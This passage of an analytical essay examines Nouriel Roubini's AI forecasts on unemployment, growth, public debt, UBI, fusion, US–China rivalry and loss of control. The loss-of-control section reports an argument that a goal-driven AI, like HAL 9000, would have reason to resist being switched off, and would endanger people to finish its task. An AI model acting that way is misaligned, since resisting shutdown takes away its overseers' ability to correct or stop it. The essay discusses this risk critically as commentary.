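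Roubini gives no model for the 80% figure under either definition. In November 2026 he said that 80% was "possible" unless "we all become superintelligent", according to BigGo Finance's *'Dr. Doom' Roubini Turns Bearish on AI* (2026). The figure is best read as a way of saying "most people". Calculating it would require estimates of which jobs AI could do at each date, how quickly firms would adopt it, and how many jobs would survive because customers prefer a person.

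### Did he reverse himself in November 2026?

Roubini had been using the 80% figure for at least 21 months when BigGo Finance called it a "significant shift" from his optimism of the previous year. Taggart (2025), in *Nouriel Roubini*, published an interview recorded on 11 February 2025 under the title "8% Interest Rates By 2030 & 80% Unemployment by 2045??". The *Podcasts* page of Roubini's website also lists the interview. In a blogger's summary of the conversation, *Roubini on AI's Double-Edged Sword* (2025), Roubini pairs 80% unemployment with growth of 8% in 20 years. The blogger produced the summary with the chatbot Grok, so the growth figure is less certain than the unemployment figure.

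| Date | US growth | Unemployment | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Perhaps 8% in 20 years | 80% by 2045 | Taggart; growth from *Roubini on AI's Double-Edged Sword* |
| April 2025 | 4% by 2030, perhaps 6% by 2040 | Not given | ThinkAdvisor |
| November 2025 | 4% by 2030, 6% by 2040, higher by 2050 | Possibly lasting "for some workers" | Hudson Bay Capital |
| Early 2026 | 4% by 2030, 10% by 2046–2050 | 80% | Television interview |
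| July 2026 | Up to 4% by 2030, 6% by 2040, 10% by 2050 | AI and robots replace a large part of the population within 20–25 years | Ma |
| November 2026 | Up to 10% by 2050 | 80% possible by 2050 | BigGo Finance |

The 80% forecast is therefore older than *Tech Trumps Tariffs*, and Roubini did not make it more pessimistic in November 2026. But reporters understandably thought he had changed his mind. In the paper, which he wrote for investors nine months after Taggart's interview, he said only that AI "could" cause persistent unemployment "for some workers". The milder wording is partly explained by the paper's focus on this decade. But the paper also discusses growth in 2040 and 2050, without indicating that he expected most people to be jobless by then.

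### Who would pay the people without work?

Roubini gives two reasons why governments will have to share out the gains. The first is political: "If you don't do it, there is a revolution," he said in the early 2026 interview, at least "as long as there is democracy". *Tech Trumps Tariffs* makes the same point by contrasting workers, who can vote, with Leontief's horses, which could not vote against the car. The second reason is underconsumption, since someone has to buy what the machines produce and a rich person cannot eat a hundred meals a day.

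The political reason is the stronger of the two. Spending need not fall if the rich invest what they save, but the threat of revolt would remain. That threat could also change the forecast, because voters might act long before unemployment reached 80%. Rajan thinks large job losses may be the most important trigger for political intervention, and that firms afraid of a backlash may hesitate to lay people off. Both the boom and the unemployment would then come more slowly.

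Roubini's remedies have always begun with taxing the winners. Around the time of *Megathreats*, he discussed using the money for UBI or for public services open to everyone, and considered giving every citizen shares in companies. He now sorts such ideas into two kinds. "Ex-post" redistribution, such as UBI, taxes some people to pay others after the market has distributed income. "Ex-ante" redistribution changes what people own or receive at the start, so that less redistribution is needed later.

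His use of "ex-ante" varies. In July 2026 he described it as "some form of socialism", in which the government takes over part of the big technology firms, Ma reports. He noted that OpenAI had reportedly discussed giving the government a 5% stake. In November his examples were a universal inheritance and universal healthcare. These policies would have very different effects. A 5% stake would add little to the 21% tax the federal government already levies on corporate profits, and citizens would need to own far more of the machines to live on the income.

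He also argues that America already has a "means-tested" UBI, because people in New York City pay marginal tax rates of 54% and the government spends the money on Medicaid, food stamps, Social Security and other benefits. The phrase contradicts itself, since means-tested benefits go only to people with low incomes and UBI goes to everyone. His examples show that large-scale redistribution is politically possible, but not that it will grow to support most of the population. California had just rejected a 5% wealth tax on billionaires when he said in November that the country was moving in this direction.

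If Roubini's growth forecast is right, the country could afford a universal basic income (UBI). With growth rising from 4% to 6% and then 10%, the US economy would be about four times its present size by 2050, so a quarter of its output would equal everything it produces today. This is why he calls the scenario optimistic. The difficult period would come earlier, when many people had lost their jobs but most of the growth had not yet happened. He warned in *Tech Trumps Tariffs* that raising taxes to pay for UBI would be hard.

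### Did the book foresee the boom?

Roubini now presents *Megathreats* as having predicted the boom, although the book treated it as the less likely of two outcomes. A forecaster who describes two outcomes should not get credit for predicting the one he considered less likely.

In the column on tailwinds he went further and said that he had predicted ChatGPT's launch in the book. In 2022 he did expect language models to take jobs, but that is different from predicting the launch.

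Roubini wrote the line "this revolution looks terminal" about jobs rather than growth, so it is consistent with his forecast of a boom. He still believes it, and his forecast of 80% unemployment is a more specific version of the same view. He has changed his mind about how likely the boom is, and about how to judge a future in which most people have no work. In 2022 mass joblessness was a central part of his dystopia, but he now calls such a future optimistic, provided that the machines' owners share what they earn.

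## How does he connect AI with debt, climate change, US–China rivalry and loss of control?

In *Megathreats*, Roubini described AI mostly as making the other dangers worse. Since 2025 he has argued that faster growth will make US public debt manageable and outweigh most of the harm from bad policy and foreign conflict. He still warns that AI could inflame the rivalry with China, but he says much less than he used to about machines escaping human control.

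### Debt

In *The AI Threat*, Roubini describes a point at which "the debt burden and AI collide". People who own capital or have scarce skills earn more as AI spreads, so they can manage their debts. Displaced workers earn less and may borrow to make up the difference. Even if they borrow nothing, their debts grow relative to their income. For someone who owes $60,000, a pay cut from $60,000 to $40,000 raises the debt from one year's pay to a year and a half's. Roubini expected a similar divide between countries, in which parts of Europe, China and North America would win, while many other countries would lose jobs to machines and have debts they could never repay. He wrote that a bigger economic pie would not solve the debt problem for most of the workers left behind.

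By November 2025 Roubini was arguing that faster economic growth would solve the US government's debt problem. In his paper for Hudson Bay Capital, he wrote that if potential growth rises towards 4%, public debt will probably stabilise and then fall as a share of gross domestic product (GDP), the economy's yearly output. He cited Congressional Budget Office (CBO) work suggesting that growth of about 2.3%, instead of the 1.8% the CBO assumes, could stabilise the ratio for two decades.

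The two positions are compatible because they concern different debtors. A boom can improve the US government's finances while laid-off workers still cannot pay their mortgages, and the 2025 paper does not cover the debts of poorer countries.

Economists use a simple rule for how the ratio of debt to GDP changes each year:

change in debt ratio ≈ (interest rate − growth rate) × debt ratio + deficit before interest

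Interest increases the debt, while economic growth increases the GDP the debt is measured against. The table applies the rule to a government with debt of 100% of GDP. Interest and growth are both "real", meaning after inflation. The last column assumes a deficit before interest of 3% of GDP, close to the US figure in recent years.

| Real growth | Real interest rate | Effect of interest and growth on the ratio | Total yearly change in the ratio |
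|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.5% | −0.5 points | +2.5 points |
| 4% | 1.5% | −2.5 points | +0.5 points |
| 4% | 3% | −1.0 point | +2.0 points |

If growth rises from 2% to 4% and the interest rate stays at 1.5%, the debt ratio improves by 2 points a year. But in early 2026 Roubini said that with growth of 3% or 4%, the real interest rate would have to be at least 3%. When new investments pay better, firms want to borrow more and savers expect a higher return. With a 3% rate, the improvement shrinks from 2 points to half a point.

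He was talking about the short-term rate that the Federal Reserve sets. The government would pay more only as it replaced maturing bonds, so the full cost would take years to build up. Still, the effect is large, and Roubini leaves it out of his argument about debt, though he says elsewhere in the same paper that faster growth pushes real interest rates up.

The ratio rises in every row of the table, so debt stabilises only if the deficit shrinks too. Faster growth could help reduce the deficit by bringing in more tax. In *Will AI pay off the West's debts?* (2025), Kenneth Rogoff, a Harvard professor and former chief economist of the IMF, doubts that growth would bring in enough. He expects advanced AI to shift income from labour to capital, which is harder to tax because its owners are fewer and more powerful and can move it abroad.

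As a made-up example, suppose an economy produces $100, of which workers receive $60 and owners $40. The government taxes workers at 30% and owners at 15%, and collects $24. AI then raises output to $150, but all the extra income goes to owners, who now receive $90. The government collects $31.50. Output has grown by 50% but revenue by only 31%, so tax revenue has fallen from 24% of GDP to 21%.

Qi (2026) reports in *黄益平对话罗伯特·鲁宾*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that former US Treasury secretary Robert Rubin made the same point at a conference in October 2026. Rubin noted that governments tax labour at much higher rates than capital.

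Roubini accepts part of this objection. He writes that politicians might squander the gains from growth, or borrow to pay for UBI because raising taxes is hard. Investors might then demand higher interest, or the central bank might print money and cause inflation. But he treats the difficulty of taxing the winners as a problem for new programmes, while Rogoff's objection also applies to the revenue that pays for existing ones. Large public stakes in AI companies could help, since a government that owns shares receives part of the profits without taxing them.

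During 2026 Roubini became more worried about public debt. In September he warned that bond yields could rise further and squeeze domestic spending if governments did not reduce their deficits, Bu reported. In an October column, *全球经济何以如此有韧性* ("Why the global economy is so resilient"), Roubini (2026) added that high deficits and debts were raising the risk of a credit crisis. He also wrote that the AI boom had begun to show signs of a bubble, which he had denied a month earlier. These are risks to his forecast, but he still thinks a good outcome is more likely. In that outcome, yields stay high mainly because of the AI boom, which would be a healthier reason than investors' fears about government finances, though governments would still pay the higher rates.

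### Climate change

Roubini's main hope for the climate is fusion, which releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as the sun does. A fusion power station would emit no carbon dioxide and would work in any weather. In *Artificial Intelligence vs. Human Stupidity*, a February 2024 column, Roubini argued that renewable energy was growing too slowly to make a significant difference, and that carbon capture and green hydrogen were too expensive. If a commercial fusion reactor could be built within 15 years, he wrote, the cheap power could run desalination plants and help feed the ten billion people alive at the end of the century. According to his website in 2025, fusion might do more than renewables to resolve climate change. The site also listed geo-engineering, which means deliberately altering the climate, for example by reflecting sunlight back into space.

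AI would help fusion mainly by speeding up research. Scientists already use it to control the superheated gas inside experimental reactors. In early 2026 Roubini said that proof of fusion had arrived since he wrote *Megathreats*. He was probably thinking of an experiment in December 2022 at the National Ignition Facility in California, where lasers delivered about 2 megajoules of energy to a fuel pellet and the fusion reaction released about 3. This was a breakthrough in physics, but the lasers drew roughly 300 megajoules from the grid, so a power station would have to do about a hundred times better just to break even.

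Fusion would also come late. Roubini hopes for the first commercial reactor in 2039, fifteen years after the column, and utilities would then need many more years to replace their existing power stations. Much of the carbon dioxide emitted in the meantime will stay in the air for centuries, so even cheap fusion in the 2040s would not undo the warming from those emissions. Roubini gives no figures for his claim that renewables are growing too slowly, and utilities can build them now.

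AI uses a great deal of electricity. In the Hudson Bay Capital paper, Roubini welcomes deregulation and higher energy production, partly because cheaper energy would attract data centres. He does not discuss the resulting emissions. If gas supplies much of the data centres' power, AI will worsen climate change for years before it can help limit it.

Roubini's 2024 column is mostly about politics. He wrote it just after the World Economic Forum in Davos, where he thought excitement about AI had distracted people from the other megathreats. He wrote that "our world is dominated far more by human stupidity than by AI", and that politicians were failing to deal with even the most obvious dangers. He argued that technology could help only if people managed its side effects and used it against those dangers. He hoped AI would one day overcome human stupidity, but warned that it would "never get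 the chance if we destroy ourselves first."

Less than two years later he was arguing that technology outweighs bad policy. He now believed that financial markets would stop politicians from doing their worst, as they did when President Trump retreated on tariffs. This argument is reasonable for tariffs and budgets, because investors lose money on those within days and sell. It works badly for climate change, because most of the damage will come decades from now and much of it will fall on people who own no shares or bonds, so investors have little reason to punish a government for it today. Roubini's 2024 argument therefore still applies to the climate, even if he was right to drop it on trade.

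### Rivalry with China

*The AI Threat* ends by suggesting that whoever controls AI may become the dominant superpower. In 2025 Roubini wrote that the winner of the AI race would stand to lead the century in economics, finance and trade, and to become the "hegemonic" military power. He takes the idea of a race for AI supremacy from *The Age of AI* (2021), by Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher.

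Roubini thinks an early lead in AI may matter more than it did with past technologies. Latecomers often did well by copying the leaders, as China did in manufacturing, and the extra growth from the first internet boom faded. But AI might keep raising the rate of growth. If one country grows 2 points a year faster than another for 20 years, its economy grows by nearly half relative to its rival's. It can then afford a much bigger army, and AI would also improve its weapons.

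Yet he also says that the race is "not purely zero-sum", and in January 2026 he predicted that both countries would do well. That is plausible for income, since a cheaper medicine or a better battery can benefit people in both countries. But only one country can have military dominance, so each government has a reason to race even if both countries would be richer by cooperating. Roubini's prediction that both economies will thrive is therefore little reassurance about war.

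His paper lists the technologies in which he thinks each side leads.

| Lead | Technologies |
|---|---|
| United States | AI, semiconductors, data centres, advanced biomedical research, quantum computing, fusion, materials science, space, defence technology, cybersecurity, farm technology |
| China | Green technology, electric vehicles, batteries and other transport technology |
| Divided | Financial technology: China leads in retail payments, the US in insurance technology, asset management and peer-to-peer lending |
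| Roughly level | Humanoid robots, with China ahead in products for consumers |

He offers no measurements to support these rankings. He puts China ahead in the technologies that can already cut emissions, and the United States ahead in the one he hopes will solve climate change. He also counts America's allies as part of its strength, including Taiwan and South Korea for semiconductors, and thinks Russia, Iran and North Korea add little to China's.

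Roubini's growth forecast depends on advanced chips, and Taiwan's factories make most of the world's supply, including those in American data centres. He warns in the same paper that the cold war between the US and China "could erupt into a hot war over Taiwan", which could cut off that supply.

He describes three ways in which AI could make conflict worse:

- **Information warfare.** America's enemies already spread material that divides its polarised society. In 2024 he wrote that AI was pushing disinformation, faked video and election manipulation "into hyperdrive".
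- **Cyberattack.** An attacker could seriously damage power, water or hospital systems as well as military targets.
- **Weapons.** Semi-autonomous systems, which carry out part of an attack without a person directing each step, could make fighting more destructive.

Roubini worries mainly about governments. Rogoff adds that AI could give small states and terrorist groups the equivalent of leading physicists and biologists. If so, an agreement between the US and China would not remove the danger.

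These warnings are somewhat at odds with what he told Bloomberg on 13 January 2026. "Technology is first order," he said in Bloomberg Law's *Roubini Sees AI Boom Offsetting Risks From Trump to Geopolitics* (2026). "Everything else, including geopolitics, is second order." He was referring to growth and markets, according to the full article, which he posted on his website. He said that investors had largely ignored geopolitical shocks for decades and that oil prices, for example, had wobbled during the 2025 fighting between Israel and Iran but soon settled.

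The war between the United States and Iran soon tested this view. In his October column, with oil back above $100 a barrel, Roubini called it the worst energy shock since the 1970s. According to the IMF forecasts he cites, world growth will slow from 3.5% in 2025 to 3% in 2026, then recover to 3.4% in 2027. The war was therefore costly, but it has not caused a global recession. Roubini mainly credits the AI investment boom, along with oil reserves, new energy suppliers and policymakers' responses. So far, the evidence mostly supports him on ordinary geopolitical shocks.

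Roubini's method leaves out events like a war over Taiwan, which would be more than an ordinary shock. The Hudson Bay Capital paper turns from the danger of war to the growth forecast with the words "leaving aside the potential negative geopolitical implications", so the forecast assumes no great-power war. That may be a sensible assumption for next year, but he applies it up to 2050. Even if the chance of such a war were only 1% a year, it would be about 22% over 25 years.

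### Loss of control

Some researchers fear that people could lose control of an AI system much more capable than themselves. In *The AI Threat*, Roubini mostly reports other people's views on this risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom ranks AI with asteroid strikes and nuclear war as a threat to humanity's existence, and the physicist Stephen Hawking worried that it "could spell the end of the human race." Elon Musk compared being ruled by an AI to being ruled by an emperor, which would be fine under Marcus Aurelius but not under Caligula. Roubini also asked Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, about the "singularity", the point at which machines surpass people and technological change becomes uncontrollable. Hassabis said it was about twenty years and five major innovations away.

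Roubini comes closest to explaining how control might fail when he borrows a point from the legal scholar Matthew Scherer. A system built to maximise some goal may pursue it even when that endangers people, so it can be dangerous "by doing what [it is] supposed to do". Roubini's example is HAL 9000, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which decides that its mission is too important for the astronauts to jeopardise. By this logic, a machine has a reason to stop people from switching it off, whatever its task, because it cannot finish the task once it is off.

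Roubini is much more committed to the claim that AI will end most work than to the claim that it could end humanity. Even his verdict that "this revolution looks terminal" is about jobs. He never asks whether engineers could build a system that lets people switch it off, or how likely they are to fail. He mentions a factory robot that crushed a worker in Germany and a self-driving Uber that killed a woman. Those deaths show that machines can be unsafe, but neither machine was pursuing a goal against its makers' wishes.

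Since then, Roubini has gone from listing superintelligence as a danger to citing it as a reason for growth. The 2025 paper forecasts that AI will progress to AGI and eventually to "artificial superintelligence", and gives this as a reason growth could exceed 6% after 2040. It discusses unemployment and war as risks, but not loss of control. In January 2026 he repeated AI companies' view that AGI was three to five years away, and said the firms that built it could grow as much as fivefold. He has not explained why investors should now be less concerned about the kind of AI that worried Hawking.

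Roubini's optimism assumes that governments will tax the machines' owners and share the money, which they can do only if people still control the machines. He saw this problem in the essay, where he joked that if politicians squabbled for long enough, computers might decide how to divide the economic pie: "By then, let's hope they have empathy."

Roubini does want at least one limit on AI. China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, reported that at an event in New York on 3 December 2026, he called for agreement that AI must never have full control of nuclear weapons. The US and Chinese governments had already accepted this principle in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

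Requiring a human to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons may not be enough protection. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, an analysis for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Slovic and Lin (2026) warn that current AI could help start a nuclear war by speeding up escalation and flooding leaders with information during a crisis. A president might then personally order a launch after a few minutes with more warnings than anyone could check.
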